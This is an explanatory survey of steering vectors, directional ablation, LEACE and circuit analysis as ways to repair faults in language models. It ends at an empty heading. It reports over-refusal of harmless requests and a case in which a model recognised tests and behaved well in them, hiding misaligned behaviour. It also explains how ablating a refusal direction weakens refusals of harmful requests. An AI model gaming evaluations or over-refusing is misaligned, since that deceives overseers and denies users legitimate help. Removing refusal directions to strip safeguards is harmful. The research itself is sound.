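# Single Directions and Circuits as a Basis for Repairing Language Model Behaviour

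## Directions, circuits and what counts as a repair

A language model is a neural network that produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Training can leave a model with behaviour its developers do not want, such as refusing harmless requests, flattering the user, repeating a common falsehood or relying on an irrelevant cue in the prompt. The usual remedy is more training. Another is to find whatever inside the model produces the behaviour and change it, which requires some description of where the fault is.

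Interpretability research, the study of what goes on inside neural networks, can describe a model's behaviour in two ways. A single direction is one vector, the average difference between the model's internal state on examples that have some property and its state on examples that lack it. A circuit is a map of the components that produce the behaviour and the connections between them. Circuits take much more computation to find than directions, so it matters whether the extra detail leads to a better repair.

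### The residual stream

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a vector, typically several thousand numbers long, and passes it through a stack of layers (32 of them in the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1). The running vector at each token position is the residual stream. Each layer computes an update from the current vector and adds it on. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the result after layer L as a plain sum, leaving out some rescaling steps:

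h_L = h_0 + (attention₁ + MLP₁) + … + (attention_L + MLP_L)

Here h_0 is the token's starting vector, and the other terms are the outputs of attention heads and multilayer perceptrons (MLPs). Attention heads, which work in parallel within a layer, bring information from other token positions to the current one. An MLP transforms the information at one position at a time and often supplies stored facts. A component "reads" the residual stream when it takes the vector as input and "writes" to it when it adds its output. An activation is the value of any of these internal vectors during a particular run.

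No coordinate of the residual stream has a special role, so a property such as politeness may correspond to a direction that mixes thousands of coordinates rather than to a single one. The linear representation hypothesis is the idea that properties correspond to directions. Barez and colleagues treat it as a useful approximation that holds in some settings, and list counterexamples.

### Computing a direction and using it

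To find a direction, a researcher collects a set A of examples with the property and a set B without it, records the activation for each example at a chosen layer and token position, and averages within each set. The difference-of-means direction is

r = mean(A) − mean(B)

Steering adds a multiple of r to an activation x while the model runs:

x → x + αr

The number α sets the strength, and a negative α pushes the model away from the property. A direction used in this way is a steering vector. Directional ablation instead removes from x whatever part of it lies along r. With u = r/|r|, the vector of length one that points along r, the operation is

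x → x − (x·u)u

The dot product x·u measures how far x extends along u, and after the operation it is zero.

A two-dimensional example shows how this works and how it goes wrong. Suppose the first coordinate of an activation measures politeness and the second measures how much the text is about travel. In the clean case, the polite examples average (3,1) and the blunt ones average (1,1). In the contaminated case, the polite examples are also more about travel and average (3,2).

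| | Clean: (3,1) and (1,1) | Contaminated: (3,2) and (1,1) |
|---|---|---|
| Direction r | (2, 0) | (2, 1) |
| Unit vector u | (1, 0) | (0.89, 0.45) |
| (1,1) after steering with α = 1 | (3, 1) | (3, 2) |
| (0,2) after ablation | (0, 2) | (−0.8, 1.6) |

The last row matters most for repair. Its activation, (0,2), has a topic component but no politeness component, so ablating the clean direction leaves it unchanged. For the contaminated direction, x·u is about 0.89, so ablation subtracts (0.8, 0.4). The activation loses a fifth of its topic component and gains a negative politeness component. The two columns use the same formulas and differ only in the choice of examples. A careful researcher therefore matches the two sets of examples on everything except the property, for instance by writing the same requests in polite and in blunt wording.

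Matching is harder with real faults. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) computed vectors for different kinds of failure on medical questions and found that 88% of each vector aligned with one shared direction, which separated incorrect from correct answers in general. Steering along the shared direction lowered performance by 12.1 percentage points.

Ablation has a further weakness, even in the clean case. It sets politeness to zero, but the blunt examples average 1, so the polite activation (3,1) becomes (0,1), with a politeness coordinate well below that of an ordinary blunt text. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) argues more generally that an ablated activation may not correspond to anything meaningful, and reports that one model, Hermes Eagle RWKV v5, produced nonsense when ablated. The toy example would avoid this problem if the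 politeness coordinate were set to the blunt average instead of zero.

### Probes, features and circuits

A linear probe is a linear classifier trained on activations to predict a property. It takes the dot product of an activation x with a weight vector w and compares the score w·x with a threshold. The vector w also defines a direction, but this generally differs from r because a good classifier accounts for how the examples spread around their averages.

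In the clean case, r = (2,0). If politeness and topic each have a variance of 1 within each group, and a correlation of 0.5, the best linear classifier points along (2,−1). It subtracts some of the topic coordinate to cancel shared noise, which places the group averages 2.3 standard deviations apart instead of 2. As a steering vector, though, (2,−1) would push every text away from travel, which has nothing to do with politeness.

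A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that learns a large collection of directions, called features, without researchers having to choose a property in advance. It rebuilds each activation as a weighted sum of a few features. Researchers then read the texts on which a feature is active and give it a label such as "apology". The method fits the suspicion that models represent more properties in the residual stream than it has dimensions, so that many directions overlap. Barez and colleagues warn that many extracted features may play no causal role.

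Features can serve as the parts of a circuit, and so can attention heads and MLPs. Formally, a circuit is a subgraph of the model's computation: its nodes are components or features, and its edges are the flows of information between them. A circuit and a direction often describe the same behaviour from different ends, as in this small sketch:

```
prompt ─► head 1 ─┐
                  ├─ write ─► politeness ─ read ─► head 2 ─► next
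prompt ─► MLP 1 ──┘           direction            MLP 2     token
```

Steering acts on the direction, in the middle of the circuit. Someone who knows the whole circuit could also edit head 1, or stop MLP 2 from reading the direction while head 2 continues to use it.

The basic tool for finding circuits is activation patching. The researcher runs the model on one prompt, replaces a component's activation with its value from a run on another prompt, and measures how much some output score changes, such as the model's preference for one answer over another. Each component needs its own run, which is slow in a large model. Attribution patching estimates all the changes at once:

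estimated change = g · (a′ − a)

Here a is the component's activation in the original run, a′ is its activation in the other run, and g is the gradient, the rate at which the score responds to small changes in a. If head 1 writes (2,0) on a polite prompt and (0,0) on a blunt one, and the score rises by 0.5 for each unit of politeness, the estimate for swapping in the blunt value is −1. Two forward passes and one backward pass give the estimate for every component. The estimate assumes that the score changes linearly with a. A variant with integrated gradients relaxes this assumption by averaging g over several points between the two runs.

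Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023), in *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, found both a direction and a circuit for a neutral trait, the positive or negative tone of a film review. They used several methods to find the direction in GPT-2 small, an early model, and then traced a circuit of nine attention heads. Some heads attend to the emotional adjective and verb and write sentiment to a later, neutral word, "movie". Others attend to all three words and write to the final position, where the model predicts the next word.

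They then replaced the circuit's activations at the adjective and verb with those from a review of the opposite tone. Swapping only the part along the sentiment direction reversed the model's prediction in 58.3% of cases, compared with 97% when they swapped the full activations. The direction therefore accounted for most of the circuit's effect, but a substantial part came from outside it.

### Predicting, changing and explaining

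Papers on directions tend to treat three claims as one, though each needs its own evidence: that a direction predicts a behaviour, that intervening on it changes the behaviour, and that it explains the behaviour.

Prediction is the easiest to establish. The researcher scores fresh examples by their position along the direction and checks the scores against the labels. A common measure is AUROC, the probability that a random example with the property scores higher than a random one without it. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. Fresh examples are necessary because reusing those that supplied the direction can inflate the result. In the medical study, removing three directions out of 4,096 dimensions cut a classifier's accuracy from 51.4% to 25.8% on the examples that had supplied the directions. When the directions came from one half of the data and the test used the other half, accuracy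 fell by 0.2 points.

To show that a direction changes a behaviour, a researcher has to intervene on it. The direction is sufficient for the behaviour, at least in the prompts tried, if steering produces it, and necessary if ablation removes it. A random direction should serve as a control, since any change to the activations alters the text somewhat. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) made this comparison on two splits of its data. Ablating a random direction at every layer changed the wording of 42 out of 50 completions in the first split and 44 in the second, but the behaviour remained. Ablating the fitted direction removed most of the behaviour, leaving 9 cases in the first split and 5 in the second. The researchers also ran an easy check for consistency by computing the direction separately on two halves of the training examples. The two results were much the same, with a cosine of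 0.82, where 1 means identical.

A direction can predict a property well but have little power to change it. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested a range of directions between a probe-like one and the difference of means in three models. The best probes reached an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98, against 0.60 to 0.89 for the difference of means. For truthfulness, however, steering along the best probe moved the model's answers only 21–64% as far as steering along the difference of means. For sentiment the best probe steered about as well, so the difference in steering depends on the property. Across 50 behaviours, *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) also found almost no relation between the success of steering and the distance between the two averages used to compute the difference of means (R² = 0.002).

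Explaining a behaviour takes more than steering it. An explanation must cover how the behaviour comes about: which components write the direction, on what inputs, and what reads it afterwards. Successful steering leaves this open, and *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) gives a mathematical reason. Many changes to an activation at a given layer have no effect on the output, because nothing downstream responds to them. Adding such a change to a working steering vector produces a different vector that works equally well. In the toy example, if later components read only the politeness coordinate, then (2,0), (2,1) and (2,50) all steer identically, and no test on the outputs could distinguish the clean direction from the contaminated ones. The difference would appear only on a prompt where a later component does read the topic. Barez and colleagues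 make a similar point about the best-known case, the refusal direction. It can make a model decline requests or stop declining them, but this does not show that it captures everything about how the model represents refusal.

A single direction can also depend on a mechanism spread across many components. *Gotta Catch them all* (2026) studied three modes of sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Even for the mode with the most specialised attention heads, switching off all of its highest-priority heads disrupted less than 5% of the layer's causal effect. The mode was easy to detect or steer, but there was no small set of heads to repair.

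A researcher may also identify a mechanism correctly and still fail to control the behaviour, since other components can compensate for an edit. Most circuits are partial too. Barez and colleagues estimate that a circuit typically explains 60–80% of a behaviour's variance.

In model repair, a diagnosis is a proposed explanation of what inside the model causes a behaviour, while an edit only has to change that behaviour. A developer can therefore repair a fault despite a poor diagnosis, or diagnose it well and still find no edit that works.

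### Reliability, specificity and side effects

An edit that improves an average score may still be a bad repair. Whether a repair is good depends on three properties, which need to be measured separately.

Reliability is how consistently the repair works across inputs, phrasings, tasks and models. Measuring it requires prompts that were not used to build the repair and a separate success rate for each kind of prompt, because an average can hide a group on which the repair does nothing or has the opposite effect. The examples used to build the repair can also give some early warning of unreliability. If two pairs of polite and blunt texts differ by (2,3) and (2,−3), their mean difference is (2,0), but each pair's difference has a cosine of only 0.55 with that mean. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) found that agreement between the individual differences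 and their mean correlates with every measure of steering success it used.

Success can also vary a lot between similar traits. In *Do LLMs "Feel"?* (2025), plain steering produced surprise in 67.71% of cases, while adjusting the neurons and heads involved in emotion produced it in every case. This is some evidence that using circuit detail makes interventions more reliable, though emotional tone is probably easier to change than most faults that need repair.

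Specificity is how far the repair changes the intended cases and leaves similar ones alone. Measuring it requires a second set of prompts that resemble the targets but whose responses should not change. For a model that refuses too much, these are harmful requests it should still refuse. Sadeghi and Becker's work on abstention shows why both sets matter. They steered models towards "I don't know" on factual questions. In Llama, abstention rose by 44 percentage points on questions where the model's wrong answers were inconsistent, but by only 5 points where it kept repeating the same wrong answer. The model also abstained on 7% of the questions it had been answering correctly. Steering only the questions that a probe had flagged reduced that loss to 2%, but also reduced the gain on the inconsistent errors by about a third.

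Side effects are changes in other behaviours or in general capability. Sadeghi and Becker measure them on neutral sentences with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the edit leaves the model's next-token probabilities unchanged and grows as they differ more from the originals. They compare directions only at equal divergence, which is sensible because otherwise the method that makes the strongest edit would look best. But neutral sentences can miss damage to a particular skill, as they acknowledge, so a thorough evaluation also needs tests of knowledge, reasoning and whatever else the model is meant to do.

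Steering a model towards some emotions can make it less accurate about facts. In *Circuit Fingerprints* (2026), factual accuracy was 100% when the model was steered towards joy, 81% for sadness and 78% for disgust. Part of the loss came from emotional sounds leaking into people's names, which turned Alexander Graham Bell into "Alexander Bonniweeper".

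## Where the disagreement began and the arguments on each side

The argument over single directions began before today's language models, with word embeddings, which represent each word by one fixed vector learned from large amounts of text. An embedding has no layers and no later computation, so it is simple to see what an edit to one direction removes and what it leaves behind.

### Removing gender from word vectors

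Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016), in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, studied an embedding trained on Google News articles that represents each word as a vector of 300 numbers. In such embeddings, differences between vectors often capture relations between words. Subtracting "woman" from "man" gives roughly the same vector as subtracting "queen" from "king", or "homemaker" from "computer programmer".

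To find a gender direction, the researchers took ten pairs of words such as "she" and "he" or "daughter" and "son", computed the difference between the vectors in each pair, and kept the direction that accounted for most of the variation in these differences. They then used directional ablation to remove it from the vector of every word that is not gendered by definition, and rescaled each vector to length one. Finally, they made each neutral word equally distant from both words in a gendered pair.

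The edit worked well in the paper's own tests. Ten crowd workers rated each of 150 analogies generated for "she" and "he". A majority saw a gender stereotype in 19% of the analogies before the edit and 6% after it. For "he is to doctor as she is to", the answer changed from "nurse" to "physician". Scores on three standard benchmarks moved by at most 0.4 points, so there was little sign of side effects.

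Bolukbasi and colleagues also described indirect bias, in which two neutral words lie close together because both have the same gender association. "Receptionist" was closer to "softball" than to "football", and they estimated that gender accounted for 67% of its similarity to "softball". After the edit, "receptionist" moved down the list of occupations on the softball side. But they had no ground truth for indirect bias and offered only a handful of examples as evidence that the edit reduced it.

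In *Lipstick on a Pig*, Gonen and Goldberg (2019) measured how much gender information remained in this embedding and in a second one, GN-GloVe, whose training concentrates gender in a single coordinate that users can discard. They labelled each word by its original position on the gender direction, then tried to recover that label from the edited vectors.

| Test | Google News embedding, before → after | GN-GloVe, standard version → debiased |
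|---|---|---|
| Sorting the 1,000 most biased words into two clusters: agreement with gender | 99.9% → 92.5% | 100% → 85.6% |
| Nonlinear classifier trained on 1,000 biased words: accuracy on 4,000 others | 98.25% → 88.88% | 98.65% → 96.53% |
| Correlation between a word's original bias and the bias of its neighbours | 0.741 → 0.686 | 0.773 → 0.736 |
| The same correlation for professions only | 0.747 → 0.606 | 0.820 → 0.792 |

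After the edit, "nurse" was no longer closer to "she" than to "he", but it was still near "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher". Typically female names were still associated with family and the arts, and typically male names with career and the sciences. Gonen and Goldberg explain that changing only one direction leaves most pairs of words about as similar as before. In their view, the gender direction measures a word's bias without determining it, and the edit mostly hides the bias.

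The main test in 2016 used analogies built from the same she–he direction that the edit targeted, so it was likely to show an improvement whatever happened elsewhere in the embedding. Tests of other repairs that start from a direction can have the same problem.

The clustering method, k-means, separates two clusters with a flat boundary, so a linear classifier could have drawn the same boundary. Much of the remaining information was therefore linearly readable. The edit had removed a direction derived from explicitly gendered word pairs, but some other direction still separated stereotypically female words from stereotypically male ones. The result does not show that linear methods as such had failed.

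### What LEACE proves

Belrose and colleagues (2023) showed in *LEACE* that an edit removes everything a linear classifier could use to predict a label if and only if every group defined by that label has the same mean vector after the edit.

If the groups have equal means, no linear classifier can do better than giving every example the same score. A linear classifier gives each example a score w·x + b, so the average score of a group equals the score of the group's mean. When the means are equal, every group therefore has the same average score. Classifiers learn by minimising a loss, and for the usual convex losses, spreading the scores around their average cannot reduce the loss. Conversely, if the means differ, some linear classifier does better than giving every example the same score.

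This result makes the difference-of-means direction special. Two groups' means differ by exactly r, so setting r to zero through directional ablation makes the means equal. For a property with two values, removing this one direction is therefore enough to prevent linear classifiers from detecting the property at that layer, on the data used to compute the direction.

Ablation makes a larger edit than necessary, however. LEACE is the edit that equalises the means with the smallest average squared change. For two groups its formula reduces to

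x → x − [w·(x − m) / (w·r)] r

Here m is the overall mean and w is a probe direction that accounts for how the examples spread. Each example moves along the difference of means, by an amount the probe determines. In the clean politeness example, r = (2,0), w = (2,−1) and m = (2,1). A blunt text about travel at (0,2) moves to (2.5,2), slightly above the average politeness of 2, because texts about travel tend to be more polite within each group. Ablation leaves this text unchanged, but its average squared change over all texts is 6, compared with 1.75 for this method.

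The choice of erasure method makes a large difference in real models too. Belrose and colleagues erased part-of-speech information (whether a word is a noun, a verb and so on) from every layer of LLaMA 7B and measured its prediction error in bits per byte of text. The error was 0.69 both in the intact model and after they erased a random subspace of the same size. It rose to 1.73 with LEACE and to 3.24 with spectral attribute removal, which is equivalent to difference-of-means ablation when there are only two groups. A researcher who used only spectral attribute removal would have greatly overestimated how much the model relies on parts of speech. Some of the harm that follows an ablation may likewise come from the method used to remove the direction.

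LEACE's guarantee does not extend to nonlinear classifiers. Suppose half of group A sits at −1 and half at +1, while all of group B sits at 0. The means are equal, but squaring the coordinate separates the groups perfectly. The MLPs in a transformer are nonlinear, so later layers may still use a property after an edit has hidden it from linear classifiers. Belrose and colleagues conjecture that no edit can reliably hide a concept from nonlinear classifiers without destroying other information, unless its designer knows in detail how the data arose. They also leave open whether a model would learn during training to store an erased concept nonlinearly.

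*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that even a linear score can have an AUROC other than 0.5 when two groups have equal means. For example, if a quarter of group A scores 3, the rest of group A scores −1 and all of group B scores 0, both groups average 0. But a random member of B outscores a random member of A 75% of the time.

A second gap appeared when Belrose and colleagues erased gender from BERT, an earlier language model, and used its vectors to predict people's professions from short biographies. Accuracy fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%, while the typical difference between women and men in how often the classifier recognised their profession shrank from 0.198 to 0.084. When the researchers refitted the classifier to the erased vectors, accuracy rose to 78.1%, but the difference grew back to 0.158, undoing about two thirds of the improvement. A likely reason is that women's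 and men's vectors can have the same mean over the whole data set but different means within each profession, a distinction that *Erasing the Wrong Thing* also draws.

### The case for stopping at directions

In *Representation Engineering*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023) make a general case for using directions in language models. They draw on two views of cognition from neuroscience. The first, which circuit research resembles, attributes cognition to connections between individual neurons. The second attributes it to patterns of activity across whole populations of neurons. They prefer the second because they think it has explained complex phenomena better. In practice, they prompt a model about a concept, for instance by asking how much of it a text contains, record the activations and fit a linear model to them.

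Zou and colleagues object that circuits take considerable manual effort to find, and they doubt that circuits could fully explain a network even in principle. Image networks that add each layer's output to a running vector, as transformers do, often keep working after researchers remove entire layers. Language models are similarly robust. Zou and colleagues consider this robustness incompatible with a purely circuit-based account.

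Automated methods such as attribution patching weaken the objection that circuits take too much work to find. Language models can still work when layers are removed, which shows that many components are dispensable, but this doesn't rule out circuits, because a circuit can contain several parallel routes to the same output. For repair, this redundancy means that an edit to one component may fail because others compensate, while an edit to the residual stream acts on the sum of their outputs.

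Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) criticise mechanistic interpretability more strongly in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*. (Hendrycks was also an author of *Representation Engineering*.) They compare language models to the weather, which meteorologists do not predict by tracking molecules. They doubt that an explanation short enough for a person to grasp could capture the behaviour of a large model, whose weights fill terabytes. They also argue that such an explanation would leave out edge cases, where risks often arise.

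Hendrycks and Hiscott also cite a 2023 DeepMind study of Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, as evidence of the field's record. Researchers spent months finding a group of components involved in one task, and those components performed worse when the format of the task changed slightly. Hendrycks and Hiscott conclude that researchers should control representations directly, and that progress on safety does not require mechanistic understanding.

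The evidence from Chinchilla is relevant to repair, since a circuit that depends on the format of the prompt is a poor guide to where to edit. The argument about compression is less convincing, because a repair requires explaining only one fault, which may be much simpler than the whole model. A single vector is also an even shorter description than a circuit, so it seems at least as likely to miss edge cases.

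Nanda and colleagues (2025) make a more practical case in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, which explains why Google DeepMind's interpretability team gave up on completely reverse-engineering neural networks. Under what they call method minimalism, the team now starts with prompting, steering, probing or reading the model's written reasoning, and turns to more complex methods only when these fail. They judge progress by proxy tasks, measurable problems on current models that stand in for the problems they expect in future ones.

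Their main example is Anthropic's audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The company's existing alignment tests showed misaligned behaviour in 0% of cases, largely because the model had become better at recognising tests and behaved well in them. When researchers subtracted a steering vector for test awareness, the rate rose to roughly 8%. The vector came from a single contrasting pair of prompts, yet SAEs did not beat it despite years of work on them.

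This is good evidence that a vector can be useful when nobody understands the mechanism behind it. It is weaker evidence about repair, because the vector suppressed the awareness only partially and was meant to make a test informative, not to fix the model. Nanda and colleagues also acknowledge that it is hard to check whether such a change reflects lower awareness or a side effect of the intervention, and knowing the mechanism would help with that check.

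They find SAEs useful for discovering things in a model that nobody was looking for, but when researchers already know what they want to study, they recommend building a data set for it. They cannot rule out that complete reverse-engineering will eventually succeed, and ask only that its practitioners also show results on practical tasks.

### The case for tracing mechanisms

Those who want fuller mechanisms do not claim to have them yet. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) sets out what the field still has to solve. Researchers from Apollo Research, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several universities wrote the paper together. Nanda was a co-author, about eleven months before his team announced its change of course.

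Part of the argument comes from the philosophy of science. Kästner and Crook argue in *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability* that studying an AI system piece by piece fails to show how it works as a whole, and that safety requires understanding the whole. They recommend the strategies biologists use to find out how an organism's parts function together. Ayonrinde and Jaburi, in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, require a mechanistic explanation to be causal and falsifiable, among other conditions. A claim such as "adding this vector makes the model polite" meets those two conditions without explaining how the model normally produces politeness.

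The concern for repair is that a vector can work for unknown reasons and then fail when conditions change. The contaminated politeness vector, for example, would fail on a prompt where a later component reads the topic. A vector might also act through a route the model never uses on ordinary prompts. A developer who has only tested the outputs would find these failures only when they occur, but could anticipate them by learning which components read the direction.

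*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a reply to Nanda and colleagues, objects to how they measure progress. It argues that researchers should "commit to understanding the machine or commit to moving the metric", and that using interpretability tools to improve a chosen score is an unstable mixture of the two. The gender case shows that a score can improve while most of the fault remains. But Nanda and colleagues themselves warn against optimising too hard for a proxy task, and advise researchers to keep looking for ways it could diverge from the real goal. The disagreement is therefore partly about whether better tests would be enough.

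Another reply, *What is the alignment macro-strategy into which pragmatic interpretability fits?*, argues that fully understanding a model might one day guarantee, for example, that it reports its beliefs honestly, and finds no equivalent in the pragmatic approach. Such a guarantee is only a hope for now. *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* argues that overlapping features and the errors of even the best tools rule out very confident conclusions.

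Mechanistic knowledge can also improve steering. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Potts lists this among the practical gains from interpretability and attributes it to causal abstraction, a method for testing whether a model's internals carry out a proposed algorithm. If he is right, a circuit may be most useful for deciding where to apply a vector, even if the final edit is still a single direction.

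In 2026 Barez and colleagues took a middle position. They argue that behavioural safety measures are not robust to failures such as deceptive alignment, in which a model only appears to share its developers' goals. They also say it is unclear whether current mechanistic methods are suitable or sufficient for the failures that behavioural methods handle badly. Their survey treats the pragmatic and ambitious programmes as two of six research orientations, each with its own trade-offs.

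### Predictions for the cases

Each of these arguments implies something about what should happen when researchers try to repair a fault.

| Argument | Prediction | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Other components compensate for an edited one (Zou and colleagues) | Edits to the residual stream hold up better than edits to a few heads or MLPs | A small edit to components removes the fault on varied prompts |
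| Short mechanistic accounts miss edge cases (Hendrycks and Hiscott) | A repair based on a circuit from one kind of prompt fails on slightly different prompts | The repair works on formats its designers did not use |
| Simple methods should come first (Nanda and colleagues) | After equal tuning, a vector does about as well as a circuit-based repair | The circuit-based repair is clearly better on the same test |
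| A vector can work for unknown reasons (the case for full mechanisms) | On new kinds of prompt, vectors lose more of their effect, or do more damage, than circuit-based repairs | Both hold up equally well |
| Removing a direction can hide a fault (Gonen and Goldberg) | The fault reappears in tests unlike those used to design the repair | The fault stays away across varied tests |
| Mechanistic knowledge improves steering (Potts) | Steering works better when a circuit determines where to apply it | A default layer or a simple search does as well |

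Several of these predictions could be true together. A vector might match a circuit-based repair on average and still fail on one group of prompts. That result would support Nanda and colleagues as well as their critics. A fair comparison gives both methods the same examples and the same amount of tuning.

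## Refusal and the repair of over-refusal

Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, and the training usually makes them refuse some harmless ones too, a fault called over-refusal or false refusal. For example, a model may refuse to explain how to kill a Python process (a running program) because the word "kill" also appears in violent requests. Over-refusal is a hard test for a repair because the edit has to remove some refusals and leave very similar ones in place.

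*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known result on refusal. In each of 13 open chat models of up to 72 billion parameters, one direction strongly controlled refusal. Adding it made the models refuse even harmless requests, and weakening it made them refuse harmful ones less.

That second effect makes the general refusal direction a poor tool for repairing over-refusal. In *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces*, Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2026) found that removing this direction from Llama 3.1 8B reduced correct refusals more than mistaken ones.

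### Separating false refusals from correct ones

In *Surgical, Cheap, and Flexible*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024) look for a part of the refusal signal that occurs in false refusals but not in correct ones. They use three sets of requests: harmful ones, ordinary harmless ones, and lookalikes, which are harmless but resemble harmful ones.

1. Compute the general refusal vector, r = mean(harmful) − mean(harmless).
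2. Compute a false-refusal vector, f = mean(lookalike) − mean(harmless).
3. Subtract from f its component along r. With u = r/|r|, this gives f′ = f − (f·u)u.
4. Ablate f′ from the activations while the model runs.

The third step is needed because lookalikes and harmful requests have a lot in common, so f and r overlap. To see what happens without it, suppose the first coordinate lies along r, the second measures whatever is peculiar to lookalikes, and later layers produce a refusal when the two coordinates add up to more than 3.5. If f = (3,2), then f′ = (0,2).

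| Average activation | Original | After ablating f | After ablating f′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary harmless | (0, 0): answers | (0, 0): answers | (0, 0): answers |
| Lookalike | (3, 2): refuses | (0, 0): answers | (3, 0): answers |
| Harmful | (4, 0): refuses | (1.2, −1.8): answers | (4, 0): refuses |

Both edits repair the over-refusal, but only the second leaves the correct refusal in place.

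Ablating f′ does not change an activation's component along r at the point of the edit, because the two vectors are at right angles. If later layers depended only on that component, the edit would have no effect. For the repair to work, they must also respond to something else, or the edit must stop them from writing more of r. A successful repair is therefore evidence that false refusals involve more than the general refusal direction.

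Wang and colleagues tested the method on five models. Without further training, it reduced false refusals while largely preserving refusal of harmful requests and general capability. They describe the capability losses as smaller than one point, although Llama 3 lost 1.1 points on ARC-Challenge, a test of school science. Even that loss is small for an edit that acts on every request.

The third step can also remove only part of the overlap. In f′ = f − λ(f·u)u, setting λ = 1 removes all of it, while a smaller λ leaves some in the vector. A developer can use λ to choose how much to weaken correct refusals in return for fewer false ones. The need for this setting suggests that the two kinds of refusal do not separate perfectly.

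### Whether false refusals share a direction

Maskey and colleagues have evidence against the method's assumption that one vector can represent false refusals in general. They gave Llama 3.1 8B several kinds of language task, including translation, sentiment analysis and decoding simple ciphers, and varied how alarming the text was. Translating an alarming sentence is legitimate, but the model sometimes refuses to do it.

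The over-refusal direction was the average activation on legitimate requests that the model refused minus the average on those it answered. Its cosine similarity with the general refusal direction was 0.41 in one of the middle layers, so the two overlapped only partially. Directions computed separately for each task also differed from one another.

The likely reason is that the middle layers organise requests mainly by task. Maskey and colleagues measured this with a silhouette score, which runs from −1 to 1 and is higher when groups are more clearly separated. The score peaked at 0.45 for requests grouped by task, but at only 0.17 for refused and answered requests within a task. A refused translation was close to other translations, not to other kinds of refused request. Steering with a separate direction for each task eliminated over-refusal and preserved more of the model's correct refusals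 than removing the general direction did.

These results come from one model, and the correct and mistaken refusals came from different data sets. A linear probe could tell the two apart from the first layer on, which Maskey and colleagues suspect reflects differences in wording. Those differences may also explain some of the gap between the directions. The baseline was removal of the general direction, a much cruder edit than the one Wang and colleagues use, so the comparison does not show how much of the benefit comes from treating each task separately and how much from separating false refusals from correct ones. The results are still a reason to test a false-refusal vector on tasks other than those its examples came from.

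### Eleven directions with nearly the same effect

Models also refuse for reasons unrelated to harm, for example when a request is incomplete. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) computes directions for 11 kinds of refusal. Six concern safety or policy, such as hate speech and help with crime. Two cover requests that exceed the model's abilities or treat it as a human being, two cover incomplete or ambiguous requests, and one covers over-refusal. Each direction is the difference of means between 32 requests that call for a refusal (or, for over-refusal, tend to provoke one) and 32 that do not.

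In Gemma 2 9B, the cosine similarity between pairs of these directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, though some pairs were almost at right angles. The safety and policy directions were more similar to each other than to the rest.

These cosines show that the directions differ, but they cannot show whether the kinds of refusal have anything in common, because ten of the 11 directions use the same pool of harmless requests. If two directions start from the same harmless average and are equally long, a cosine of 0.5 means that the harmless average and the two refusal averages are all the same distance apart. Three unrelated points at equal distances would give the same value.

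Steering gives better evidence on that question. Joad and colleagues built a test set of 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests, chosen so that the unsteered model refused half of each. Steering Gemma along any of the 11 directions raised the refusal rate to 92–100% for harmful requests and 93–100% for harmless ones. The share of correct decisions stayed between 49% and 52%, so steering made the model refuse more without making it better at choosing what to refuse.

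Llama 3 8B and Qwen 7B behaved similarly, except that the direction for incomplete requests produced only 65% refusal and 70% over-refusal in Llama and had almost no effect in Qwen.

Rates so close to 100% leave little room for differences, so weaker steering gives a fairer comparison. Refusal and over-refusal again rose together when the steering was weaker. The directions for refusals unrelated to safety took effect a little more gradually.

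The wording of the refusals depended on the steering direction. Steering along the direction for requests that treat the model as human made it stress that it is not human. The direction for incomplete requests produced short expressions of confusion, and some policy directions produced moral judgements or professional disclaimers.

Joad and colleagues examined SAE features to explain how different directions could have such similar effects. They scored each feature by how much more often it was active on harmful requests that the model correctly refused than on harmless ones it correctly answered, and kept the ten highest-scoring features for each kind of refusal. A few features recurred across the different kinds. Many others appeared in only one or a few kinds and matched particular styles or subjects, such as legal disclaimers.

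On this account, two directions might be (1,1,0) and (1,0,1), where the first coordinate is the shared core and the other two are different styles. Their cosine similarity is 0.5, but steering along either one adds the same amount to the core. The model therefore refuses equally often in both cases, though it words its refusals differently.

Two further tests support this. Directions rebuilt from the selected features closely matched the originals, with cosine similarities mostly between 0.85 and 0.97. Steering with the average of the ten features raised both refusal and over-refusal, while randomly chosen features had a much weaker effect. The feature labels are less certain, because a language model wrote them and described some of the shared features as being about harm in one data set and about the model's abilities in another.

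Adding the safety direction was enough to make the models refuse almost any request, but removing it had a less uniform effect. After the researchers removed it, the models still refused roughly 30–50% of requests in the categories unrelated to safety. A single safety direction therefore explains only part of the models' refusal behaviour.

The SAE description did not improve control in this study. Steering Gemma with the selected features raised the share of correct decisions to 56% at best. In Llama, the features for help with crime lowered that share to about 30%, because the model refused 98% of harmless requests and only 59% of harmful ones. But these vectors all included the shared core, which a repair for over-refusal should leave unchanged. Step 3 of Wang and colleagues' method probably comes close to leaving it unchanged, since subtracting the component along r should remove most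 of the core from the false-refusal vector.

An SAE could also supply the repair itself. A workshop paper, *Single Feature Tips the Balance*, reports that intervening on one SAE feature reduced over-refusal, maintained safety and capability, and outperformed earlier methods based on ordinary directions. An SAE feature is itself a single direction, so if the result holds more widely, the advantage would come from a better choice of direction.

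### Cones of refusal directions

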